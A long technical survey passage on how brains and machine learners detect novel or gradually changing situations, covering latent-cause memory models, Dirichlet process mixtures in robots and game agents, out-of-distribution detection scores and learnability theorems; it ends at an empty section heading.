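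Older studies found similar effects with faces and reaching movements. Wallis and Bülthoff showed people a rotating face that gradually turned into a different face. These viewers were more likely to mistake the final face for the original person than people who saw the same images in scrambled order. Kagerer and colleagues had people reach for a target while the visual feedback rotated, either suddenly or gradually. When the rotation ended, those who had experienced the gradual change made larger errors in the opposite direction. This suggests that the gradual rotation changed their ordinary way of reaching, whereas the sudden rotation led people to form a separate memory for it.

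Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert developed the COIN ("contextual inference") model in 2021 to explain how people store and recall such motor memories. For each context, the model estimates the disturbance that a movement must overcome, such as a force pushing the hand sideways. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* explains that the motor command is an average of these estimates, weighted by each context's probability, and that every observation updates each context in proportion to its probability. The model can also infer a context that the person has never met, which *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* describes as learning new contexts.

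Suppose one context calls for a push of 10 newtons and another for none. A person who is 80% sure of being in the first context pushes with 8 newtons. If that confidence falls to 20%, the push falls to 2 newtons, although the person's memory of what each context requires hasn't changed. Performance can therefore change because the person's belief about the context has changed, without any forgetting.

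Researchers had usually explained spontaneous recovery in movement by combining a process that learns and forgets quickly with one that does both slowly. COIN replaces these with a single mechanism, in which a memory returns once the person believes its context has returned. Columbia University reports that the researchers behind COIN confirmed this in new experiments. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* points out that a model with several learning rates can also produce spontaneous recovery, so recovery alone does not show which explanation is right.

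### What the latent-cause models do not explain

Cochran and Cisler (2019), in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, simulated a range of classic experiments and found several effects that the 2017 model did not reproduce at the settings they used. One is that animals rewarded on only some trials keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. In another, backwards blocking, a learner finds that two cues together bring a reward, then that one of them brings it alone, and comes to expect the reward less from the other cue even though that cue is absent. The 2017 model cannot do this because it changes associations only for cues that are present. Their own model also uses latent states and reproduced both effects, so these failures are evidence against the 2017 model but not against latent-state models in general.

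The 2017 model is also flexible enough to explain the same deficit in opposite ways, which makes it harder to refute. *Misclassification in memory modification* (Huang, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) fitted the model to data from mice with mutations that produce some of the brain changes of early Alzheimer's disease. After a reminder shock, less fear returned in these mice than in ordinary mice. The fitted model could explain this by either of two plausible faults, grouping too many observations under one cause or splitting them too finely.

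A more fundamental challenge comes from Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, who argue that animals mainly store how often a reward was preceded by a cue, not how often the cue was followed by a reward. The animal works out its expectation from the stored value with Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

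During ordinary extinction, P(reward) falls to zero, so the animal stops responding. But without rewards it learns nothing more about what comes before them, so the stored value survives. This explains rapid relearning without assuming a second latent cause. It also implies that the way to erase the memory is to give rewards without the cue, which Jeong and colleagues call retrospective extinction.

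Researchers trained mice on two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time, and measured how much the mice licked in anticipation. One group then heard A without rewards. The other group also heard A without rewards, but mixed with trials in which B was still rewarded half the time. Both groups later went through ordinary extinction of B. When A and B brought rewards again, the first group relearned A within a few trials. The second group needed as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned A. Mice given the mixed trials did relearn A quickly if the researchers suppressed the activity of their dopamine neurons when the rewards came after B. This suggests that dopamine at the time of the reward is necessary for erasing what the mice had learned about A.

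The Bayesian latent-cause models that Jeong and colleagues simulated, including the 2017 one, did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups. An older model by Redish and colleagues did reproduce it, because the rewarded B trials make the situation resemble the original training, so the learner revises the old association. That model did not explain the dopamine result, though this might have been due to its details. Jeong and colleagues therefore tested the assumption, shared by all these models, that what happens to the memory depends on which cause the animal infers during extinction.

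A third group heard only A, without rewards, for five daily sessions, as the first group had. According to the latent-cause models, the old memory should by then have been stored under its own cause and protected from change. These mice heard B with rewards only in later sessions. They still relearned A slowly, although the rewards came more than two days after they had stopped responding to A. This is strong evidence against the models' account of when a memory changes. The rival theory is also incomplete, since Jeong and colleagues have to add generalization between cues to explain why responses to A faded more slowly in the second group.

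Jeong and colleagues also suggest that during gradual extinction, rats may learn that shocks are rare while the memory linking tone and shock stays intact. The 2013 experiments cannot exclude this because they measured how much fear returned, not how quickly the rats would relearn it. But the gradual and reverse groups received equally many shocks, so an explanation based on rarity would have to give the later tones more weight. The behavioral benefit of a gradual schedule is better established than the claim that it rewrites the old memory.

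### How slow change escapes notice

A machine built to infer latent causes would be prone to missing slow changes, whether or not animals infer such causes. Suppose that a quantity rises by 0.03 at every step and that the learner corrects 30% of its error each time. The gap between its estimate and the true value soon levels off at 0.03/0.3, or 0.1. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap half that size is poor evidence for a new cause. After 100 steps, the quantity has risen by 3, or 15 standard deviations, and the learner still attributes it to the original cause. A sudden change of that size would have been unmistakable.

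Adding up errors over time is an obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. Cochran and Cisler's model keeps a running total of how much better a perfect prediction would have fitted each outcome. It subtracts a fixed allowance δ on every trial, never lets the total fall below zero, and adds a latent state when the total passes a threshold. With a single latent state, the total changes on each trial by

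E² / (2σ²) − δ

where E is the error and σ is the learner's estimate of the usual size of its errors. Ordinary errors contribute 0.5 per trial on average, so the allowance has to be larger than that to avoid constant false alarms. The steady gap in the example adds only 0.125. With an allowance of 0.7, the total would still tend to fall back to zero, although an occasional run of large errors could trigger a new state by chance. The model also keeps updating σ, so it gradually comes to treat the extra error as normal.

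Comparing new observations with an unaltered record of the early ones would expose the drift. In the example, the quantity is three standard deviations from its starting point after 20 steps. But the comparison would not show whether the change mattered. A learner should usually follow a slow change, such as the air cooling toward evening or a sensor aging. Slow change is dangerous when it leads to a situation that calls for a different action, because a system that consulted a person only after inferring a new cause would carry on without asking.

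## Machine learning models that can add new causes

A machine learner can also use a prior that allows for new causes. Such a model usually starts from a mixture model, which treats each observation as the product of one of several components, such as bell curves with different centers. The designer fixes the number of components in an ordinary mixture, but a Dirichlet process mixture can always add another. It assigns observations to components by the Chinese restaurant process. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a Dirichlet process has a concentration parameter α and a base distribution, from which the model draws the parameters of each new component. The base distribution therefore determines what a new component can look like. Statisticians call these models Bayesian nonparametric, and their number of parameters can grow with the data.

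### A robot with several models of its own movement

In *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018) gave simulated robots a prior of this kind. Their method, MOLe, keeps several neural networks, each of which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. A controller uses these predictions to plan the robot's movements. Each network stands for a "task", such as walking normally or walking with a disabled leg, but nobody tells the robot which task it faces or how many there are.

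A large network normally needs far more data than a robot collects in a few steps. The researchers therefore used meta-learning, which means that they trained one set of starting weights on many related tasks until a few corrections were enough to improve the predictions. Every new network starts from these weights. At each time step, MOLe does the following:

1. It calculates how probable the last few movements are under each existing network.
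2. It makes a candidate network by adjusting the starting weights to some nearby observations. These are separate from the ones it uses for scoring, so the candidate gets no credit for data it has already fitted.
3. It multiplies each network's score by a prior weight. For an existing network, this is the sum of the probabilities it received at earlier steps, and for the candidate it is α.
4. It corrects every network toward the latest data, in proportion to that network's probability, so an improbable network hardly changes.
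5. It keeps the candidate if the candidate is more probable than every existing network.

The controller then plans with the network that best fits the latest data.

As a simplified example, suppose the robot predicts a single quantity, a good network usually misses it by about 1 unit, and α is 1. The only existing network has a weight of 300. It missed by 1.5 units on each of the last ten steps, while the candidate missed by 1. Each step multiplies the candidate's likelihood relative to the existing network's by e^((1.5² − 1²)/2), or 1.87, so ten steps multiply it by 518. The candidate's probability is 518/(518 + 300), or 63%, so MOLe adds it. With a window of only five steps, the factor would be 23 and the candidate's probability would be 7%, so MOLe would keep using the existing network.

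In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner was trained on gentle slopes and then tested on steep hills and basins. MOLe performed well without adding a second network, apparently because small corrections to the starting weights were enough for every slope. Two comparison methods without meta-learning failed on the same slopes, so the terrain was not simply easy. A change that looks like a new situation to a person may therefore need no new component.

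For motor faults, the researchers trained the runner with one faulty motor at a time and tested it on harsher faults, such as all the motors running in reverse. A single network that kept learning did well if the fault lasted for the whole trial. If faults came and went, that network lost its earlier skills, while MOLe recognized when a familiar condition returned and switched back to the matching network. In another test, a six-legged crawler walked straight, turned, and sometimes had a crippled leg. The single network performed within 10% of MOLe during the first 500 steps of normal walking, but its performance was 200% lower during the last 500.

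These experiments all took place in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage. MOLe, like the rat that hears a tone without a shock, can detect a change only after its old predictions have failed, so a physical robot could fall and be damaged before MOLe detects the change.

### Newer systems

Much of the later work belongs to continual learning, in which a system must learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups MOLe with LLIRL, which also uses the Chinese restaurant process to expand a library of models. It contrasts them with HyperCRL, which uses one fixed-size network to generate the model for each task instead of expanding a library.

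The game-playing agent in *AXIOM* (2025) uses separate mixture models instead of neural networks. They cover the objects on the screen, their types, how they move and how they interact, and each can add components up to a fixed maximum. AXIOM scores each observation under every existing component and under an empty one. It adds a new component if the empty one's density, multiplied by a parameter α, is higher than the best existing score. Every 500 frames, it also tries to merge components that make similar predictions about interactions.

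The AXIOM paper compares AXIOM with two deep-learning agents on ten simple games, with 10,000 steps of play in each. The paper describes AXIOM as equal or better in every game, but its reported averages put AXIOM ahead of both agents in six games, tied with the better one in two, and behind both in two. AXIOM's largest leads were in Gold, where it scored 190 points against −21 for the better of the other two agents, and Hunt, where it scored 206 against 6. When AXIOM could not merge components, these scores fell to 45 and 48, so merging components mattered as much in these games as the ability to add them.

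*MedCRP-CL* (Gao, 2026) applies the idea to a larger model that outlines organs and diseased areas in medical images. When a new task arrives, the system either assigns it to an existing group or opens a new group with its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. Across 16 tasks, the system's outlines had an average overlap score of 73.3% with the correct ones, and its performance on earlier tasks fell by only 4.1%. But it decides whether a task is new from the task's text description, such as "ultrasound of breast lesion", not from the images. It would therefore assign an unusual scan with an ordinary description to an existing group.

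*Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a memory of problem-solving strategies for language models. After answering a question, the model writes down the strategy it used. The memory adds a new component if the probability that the strategy belongs to no existing component passes a threshold. On 916 hard mathematics problems, the model Granite-4.2-30B solved 34.6% with this memory and 31.6% with a fixed one. Some of the gain may have come from additions to existing components. The researchers built the initial memory without regard to whether the answers were correct, so a new component can hold a bad strategy.

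SEM, a neural-network model of latent causes, trains a separate network for each cause. This keeps new learning from damaging old knowledge, but it also keeps the causes from sharing knowledge. In *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later used one network for all causes and gave each cause its own random vector as an extra input. When trained on a series of related curves, this network learned the later ones faster than SEM did and forgot only a little of the earlier ones.

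*A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* (Hummos, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuraGEM, a model with no explicit list of causes. It combines slowly changing weights with a few units whose activity changes quickly after an error. When the context switches, the activity shifts and the weights stay almost the same. The researchers tested the model on short sequences from two hidden contexts. In each sequence, one step identified the context and another was random. When the contexts alternated from one sequence to the next, the fast units tended to follow the random step. In some runs, they kept following it even after each context began to last for many sequences, and some people in the original experiment also failed to recover. When the researchers switched off the fast updates during the alternating phase, later learning was normal. The model had enough capacity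 to learn the right structure, but an early wrong guess kept it from doing so.

### New components of a familiar kind

A model that uses a Dirichlet process can add new components, but only of a kind fixed in advance. Each new component in MOLe is another network that predicts the robot's next state, and each new way of moving in AXIOM is another linear rule. If the true cause is of a different kind, such as a person deliberately steering the robot away from a hazard, the model can only add another description of how the robot moves.

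AXIOM shows a milder form of this problem. When its developers changed the colors of all the objects halfway through a game, it correctly detected a change but mistook the recolored objects for new types, so it had to relearn how each one behaved. Its score dipped and then recovered. Changing the objects' shapes caused no such trouble. The developers could prevent the dip by telling the system in advance that colors might change, so that it identified objects by shape alone.

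A model can also add a new component that fits badly. In the MOLe example, suppose that the old network misses by 10 units at each step and the candidate by 9.9. Over ten steps, this small difference makes the data about 21,000 times more likely under the candidate, which gives the candidate a probability of almost 99%. MOLe would add it and plan with it, although its errors are almost ten times as large as they should be. Being able to add hypotheses therefore does not remove the earlier problem, in which a system becomes confident in a wrong hypothesis because the others fit even worse.

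### Why the number of components need not settle

Researchers often read the number of clusters in such a model as the number of real groups in the world. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) describes how biologists used Dirichlet process mixtures to count the distinct populations in a species, including one analysis of 216 impalas. The paper then proves that this method can fail even when the data come from a fixed number of components of exactly the assumed shape, because the posterior probability of that number does not converge to 1, however much data arrives.

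The reason is how the prior divides items among clusters. If there are two clusters, the probability that they have sizes a and b is proportional to 1/(a × b), which favors very unequal sizes. With 1,000 items in two clusters, there is a 13% chance that one cluster has a single member, but only about a 5% chance that both have between 400 and 600. The prior therefore penalizes splitting off a single item only slightly, and such splits always remain somewhat plausible under the model. In simulations with four true components, Miller and Harrison found the four large clusters along with tiny extra ones.

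They regard this as a misuse of the model, not a defect in it, because the same mixtures estimate the overall distribution of the data very well, and a tiny extra cluster hardly affects that estimate. The theorem also covers only a fixed α, so its result may not hold when the learner infers α from the data. Many researchers ignore very small clusters. This is reasonable when counting impala populations but risky when detecting novelty, because the first example of something new also forms a cluster of one.

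Another remedy is to assume a finite number of components and put a prior on that number. This recovers the true number if the components have exactly the assumed shape, but *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that it fails if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong. Suppose one real group has a slightly lopsided distribution and the model uses symmetrical bell curves. One curve fits a small sample well. A larger sample reveals the mismatch, so the model adds a second curve to correct it, then others to correct what remains.

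In the proof, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution as data accumulate. But a mixture with any given number of curves can only come so close, so the probability of every finite number falls to zero. If the designer sets a maximum, the estimate typically ends up there. Cai and colleagues saw the effect in gene-expression data, where the estimated number of groups appeared precise at each sample size but was larger for larger samples. They proved the result for finite mixtures and only conjectured that it holds for Dirichlet process mixtures.

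Given these results, a new component in a long-running system is weak evidence that anything has changed. The system may have added it to separate off a stray observation or to correct the shape of an old component.

### Checking whether any component fits

The rules described so far only compare components with one another. A posterior predictive check, one of the checks Gelman and Shalizi recommend, compares the observed data with data that the fitted model generates. The analyst draws a set of parameters from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and calculates a summary of it, such as the largest value. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the analyst checks where the real summary falls among the simulated ones. If it lies beyond nearly all of them, the model does not produce data like those observed.

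Suppose a robot has added a new network, and its next 100 prediction errors are of the expected size. MOLe's model treats successive errors as independent, so the sign should change from one error to the next about half the time. Sets of 100 errors simulated from the model would average 49.5 sign changes, with a standard deviation of 5. If the real errors change sign only 20 times, almost six standard deviations below that average, then something the network does not represent is pushing the robot in one direction for several steps at a time.

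A check on the average size of the errors would have missed this. The designer still has to decide which features of the data to check, but does not have to specify an alternative explanation. A check is too lenient if it uses the same data that the model was fitted to, so fresh data are better. Given enough data, any imperfect model will fail, so the size of the discrepancy matters as well as its statistical significance. A check that looks for a pattern across 100 errors cannot help with a decision that depends on the first error.

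### An agent that revises the rules of its game

*An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, by Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, describes Coltrane, an agent built around 2021 that tests how well its model fits what it observes and searches for new explanations. Coltrane plays Monopoly while the researchers change the rules without telling it. For each part of the game, it keeps a few hypotheses and leaves open the possibility that none is true. A roll of 8 on one die immediately rules out an ordinary die. A loaded die takes longer to detect, because Coltrane has to collect rolls until a statistical test shows that a fair die is very unlikely to have produced them.

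Coltrane then generates new hypotheses, starting with small changes to the old ones. If one property costs twice its usual price, the doubling might apply only to that property, to all properties of that color, or to every price and rent on the board. Coltrane keeps each hypothesis until later observations contradict it, and meanwhile plans its moves using the best current one.

In the team's own tests of 11 rule changes, Coltrane won 545 of 1,100 games with novelty detection on and 484 with it off. Two drastic changes, one of which stretched the Boardwalk property over ten spaces, account for 43 of the 61 extra wins. Under the other nine, Coltrane won 420 of 900 games with detection on and 402 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When outside evaluators chose the changes and kept them secret, Coltrane reported novelty in 66% of the affected games. Its win rate against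 three opponents was 50% before the changes and 52% after.

Detection did not always lead to a useful response. Coltrane also played a version of Minecraft in which it had to collect materials and build a pogo stick. In the team's tests, it detected all eight types of change perfectly. But when fences appeared around the trees, its score fell from its usual 173,000 to zero. The score also fell to zero when the walls around the playing area changed material, although this had no bearing on the task. Apparently, the planner ran out of time because it had so many new objects to consider.

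### Opening a component or telling a person

A person could have told Coltrane in one sentence that the walls did not matter, but its design includes no step for consulting anyone. MOLe and AXIOM also add a component and continue without consulting a person. MOLe's controller can start planning with a new network as soon as it is added, when the network has learned from only a handful of observations. This may be acceptable in a game or a simulator, but where mistakes could cause serious harm, the system would be relying on its least tested model when it has the least information about its surroundings.

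Other designs can detect an unfamiliar situation without adding a new cause to the model. The system in *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) has a separate expert for each task it has learned. It pairs each expert with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it. Autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly, so if the error is above the stored threshold for every expert, the system can label the input "unseen" instead of choosing the expert with the lowest error. A designer could make that label trigger a request for help, a handover or a safe stop.

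The rule for contacting a person should be separate from the rule for adding a component. Designers usually choose α to get good predictions, not to weigh the disruption of an interruption against the harm of a mistake. A harmless new floor surface may need its own component, but the robot doesn't need to ask anyone about it. The coffee robot should ask about the vase even if it can predict that a falling vase will break without adding a component.

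## Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

A system with a fixed list of categories can still use an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to flag inputs that look unfamiliar. Most research on these scores concerns image classifiers, and many of the scores use numbers that a classifier already computes.

A neural classifier first turns an image into a list of features, f, often several hundred numbers or more. Its last layer combines these into one number per class, the logit zₖ, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

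pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Four common scores are arranged here so that a higher value means a less familiar input:

| Score | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 1 − maxₖ pₖ | The classifier is unsure which known class to choose |
| Energy | −log Σₖ e^(zₖ) | No known class has a high logit |
| Mahalanobis distance | minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μₖ) | The features are far from the average of every known class |
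| Likelihood | −log p(x) | A model of the familiar images gives this image a low density |

Energy uses information that the probabilities discard. Logits of 4 and 1 give the first of two classes a probability of 95%, and so do logits of 14 and 11. But the energy is −4.05 for the first pair and −14.05 for the second, so the input with the smaller logits counts as less familiar.

In the Mahalanobis formula, μₖ is the average feature list of class k, and the matrix S describes how the features normally vary. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, and they vary independently. If an input differs from the class average by 5 on each feature, the first contributes 25 to the score and the second only 0.25. The likelihood score comes from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training images, so it needs no classifier.

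The first three scores look good on standard tests. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports average AUROCs over six sets of OOD images of 0.92 for highest class probability, 0.93 for energy and 0.92 for Mahalanobis distance. The scores differ much more at a particular threshold. If the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar images, highest class probability misses 41% of the OOD images, energy 27% and Mahalanobis distance 56%, compared with 95% for a score that ranks images at random.

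### Features the classifier never needed

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of formula, because training teaches a classifier to separate its known classes from each other but not from anything else. They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from trucks without the details that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

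Scores based on logits can fail in the same way because the logits are calculated from the features. When Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, it classified many dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks.

These classifiers distinguished only two or three classes. To test whether more classes would help, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave each network an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which is information no real detector would have. On the hardest OOD set, which contains ImageNet-style photographs of other classes, even the oracles could not fully separate familiar from OOD images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible.

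That claim is too strong, because the oracle experiment shows the limits of one family of methods more than the limits of detection in general. The oracle was linear, so it could not find the curved boundaries that Mahalanobis distance can produce. It also used only the features from the second-to-last layer, and other parts of the network may hold information that those features lack. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a detector that uses more than those features and reports that the detector consistently outperforms recent competitors.

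A second experiment explains much of the gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to find the combinations of features that best separated them from the familiar ones, then calculated Mahalanobis distance from those combinations alone. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The features already contained much of the necessary information, but irrelevant variation obscured it.

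The right choice depends on the kind of novelty, so a designer who does not know what kind to expect cannot make it in advance. In one network, the 32 combinations chosen for the hard set improved detection on that set but worsened it for photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

Uncertainty about the class causes a separate problem. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with the hard OOD set, the AUROC fell to around 0.6. Conversely, the networks were often confident about close-ups of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Every logit-based score they tried did about as well as guessing on these close-ups.

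### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

One proposed remedy is to measure only the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Researchers often do this with an ensemble, several networks trained separately on the same task. The uncertainty of their averaged prediction has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

Suppose one network gives "truck" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement. If both networks had given 50%, the disagreement would be zero and the whole bit would count as chance. But the disagreement is also zero if both networks give "truck" a probability of 95% for an image of a dog, so the disagreement score doesn't flag the image.

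Li and colleagues argue that more training data makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect by disagreement, because the networks come to agree. They tested this on a classifier trained to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks, using an approximate Bayesian version of its last layer. As the familiar data increased, detection declined toward the level of a single network. The result may not hold for every ensemble. A linear last layer can vary little once the data have fixed it, but more flexible networks can agree on all the familiar images and still disagree on others, however much familiar data they have.

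Outlier exposure adds OOD examples to the training data. The network is trained to assign equal probability to every known class for these images, which Li and colleagues gave a weight of 0.5 in training. In their experiment, this improved detection for most sets of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar kinds of objects whose appearance had changed. The network had learned to assign low confidence to many inputs that it could otherwise have classified correctly.

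Adding a separate class for outliers has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognized that bottles and cans belonged to neither known class, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. As with the "something else" hypothesis, a designer has to say what the alternative looks like.

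Larger models trained on more varied images do better because they learn more features. When highest class probability was used to flag OOD images in the hard set, a small network missed 83% of them and the largest one tested missed 56%. The oracle still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC for that largest model. Combining scores helped on some image sets but not others.

### The case for detection

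These scores may still be useful even if most of this evidence holds, because the hardest tests use new classes that closely resemble the old ones, and many real surprises are easier to recognize. Li and colleagues themselves recommend training on many classes if a system has to use a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Detecting every change in the inputs may also be the wrong goal. Li and colleagues tested scores on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The scores did no better than random ranking at detecting sentence pairs from a different collection, missing at least 95% of them. These pairs came from image captions but had the same three possible labels as the training data, so there is no reason to flag them if the model can label them correctly.

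Partly for this reason, much recent work treats an input as a problem only if the model gets it wrong, according to Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *OODBench*. They add that the older definition, a class missing from the training data, makes little sense for models trained on enormous collections of images and text, because nobody can list all the classes in that data. They therefore tested ten models on common objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form, and the models made more mistakes on these than on ordinary examples.

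Highest class probability is a more natural score for this new goal because it at least concerns the model's answer. However, it still misses a dog that a classifier confidently labels as a truck, which is a failure under either definition.

### Why likelihood can mislead

A generative model seems better suited to the task because it learns what familiar images look like. But the odds that an image x is OOD also depend on how likely the alternative would be to produce it:

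odds of OOD = prior odds × p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

The model supplies only the denominator of the ratio, which is the image's density under the familiar distribution. If that density is low but the density under the alternative is even lower, the image is more likely to be familiar.

An image can also have high density without being typical. Suppose a model describes small color images as 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The image with the highest density has every number at zero, which makes it a uniform gray square. Its density is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of an ordinary image. Yet the model would almost never produce it, because the squares of the numbers in an ordinary image add up to about 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78.

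Real generative models have also given some unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. Normalizing flows, which calculate exact densities, tend to learn how neighboring pixels are related rather than what the picture shows. Smooth, simple images can therefore get high likelihoods whatever they show.

A detector could instead check whether an image is typical, for example by comparing its sum of squares with the usual value. This would catch the gray square, but checking the average of the numbers would not, because that average should be close to zero for typical images too. As with posterior predictive checks, someone has to choose what to compare.

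In another example from Li and colleagues, dogs and cats are equally common, but there are 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, so each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would rate an ordinary dog as far more unusual than an ordinary cat, which wouldn't help someone trying to detect animals that are neither.

Improving the model does not necessarily improve detection. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar values gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it is the same at −2 as at 2. A badly wrong model, centered far below zero, would assign lower density to larger values and reach 0.92. Li and colleagues found that improving the fit of flows trained on photographs of faces eventually made them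 worse at detecting other images.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. One trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at flagging photographs of plants and animals from another collection as unfamiliar but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them. The autoencoders that label a task "unseen" when reconstruction is poor could likewise miss unfamiliar tasks that they reconstruct well.

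### What the learnability theorems prove

These failures raise the question of whether any method could detect every kind of novelty. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that sees only familiar examples and must choose a rule for accepting or rejecting new inputs. They call detection learnable if, for every permitted pair of familiar and OOD distributions, the rule's expected error approaches the lowest available error as the number of examples grows.

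If familiar and OOD inputs can be identical, this is generally impossible. Suppose that a certain image is equally likely to come from either source. If one input in ten is OOD, the learner should accept the image, and if nine in ten are OOD, it should reject it. The training examples contain no OOD inputs, so they cannot show which case applies. Formally, learnability requires that for every OOD share α,

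min R = (1 − α) min R(familiar) + α min R(OOD)

Here R is a rule's error rate, and each minimum is taken over all the rules available to the learner. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on OOD inputs. The right side is therefore zero if both rules are available. The left side is above zero when the distributions overlap, because any single rule misclassifies some inputs in the region they share.

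Detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that if these can be any two non-overlapping distributions, fully connected networks can learn detection only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32-by-32-pixel color images, so the guarantee has little practical value by itself.

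*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, extends the theorems to AUROC. It also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, including cases where OOD images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The theorems rule out a detector that works everywhere but allow for ones that work on particular kinds of novelty.

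Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability. The earlier work required the same number of examples to be enough for every permitted pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri let the number depend on the pair, so the learner may need far more data for some pairs than for others. Even then, detection is not always possible when the only assumption is that familiar and OOD inputs never overlap.

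Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever some available rule is perfect and the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary learning. The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite sample of familiar numbers does not show which number to reject. A learner that rejected every number it had not seen would also reject many familiar numbers missing from its sample.

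The positive results need stronger assumptions. Suppose every OOD input is known to be more than a distance τ from every possible familiar input. The learner can then accept everything within τ of a training example without ever accepting an OOD input. With more examples, the accepted region covers more of the familiar inputs. If there is also a known limit on how far apart familiar inputs can be, the same number of examples is enough in every case. Garov and Chaudhuri proved similar results for non-overlapping distributions whose densities change smoothly.

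The number of examples can still be enormous. If familiar inputs fill a 20-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ, covering it takes more than 5²⁰ examples, or about 95 trillion. Real images occupy a much smaller part of the space of possible inputs, which may be why practical detectors work. The guarantee also depends on how the system measures distance. In the earlier experiment, for example, the classifier's features left no gap between the dogs and the cats.

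### A trained class in the test set

Benchmark scores mean little if the supposedly unfamiliar inputs are familiar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector tested on scanned documents. A score that low means the detector usually ranked the out-of-distribution documents as more familiar than the ordinary ones. Yet a classifier trained with the correct labels could separate the two groups perfectly.

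The "OOD" documents were memos, a class the model had trained on. Memos were also in the data that defined what counted as familiar. The detector correctly scored them as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as an error. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the detector's AUROC on them rose to 0.911. Plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937, so the more elaborate detector had no advantage after the retraining.

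Such a leak may be present when a trained classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly but every ordinary detector does poorly. In controlled tests, this check identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Balachandran then applied it to 24 standard pairs of familiar and OOD image sets. It flagged only one pair, which Balachandran attributes to the similarity of the two image collections and not to a leak. Leaks of this kind therefore do not explain the poor results on standard benchmarks.

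Another kind of contamination is more common. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that more than half of the images in some widely used OOD sets showed objects from the familiar classes. A detector that accepts such an image may be correct, even though the benchmark counts this as an error.

The gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after the document benchmark was repaired. Across 19 clean tests, a classifier with access to the correct labels reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it.

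### The coin that moved

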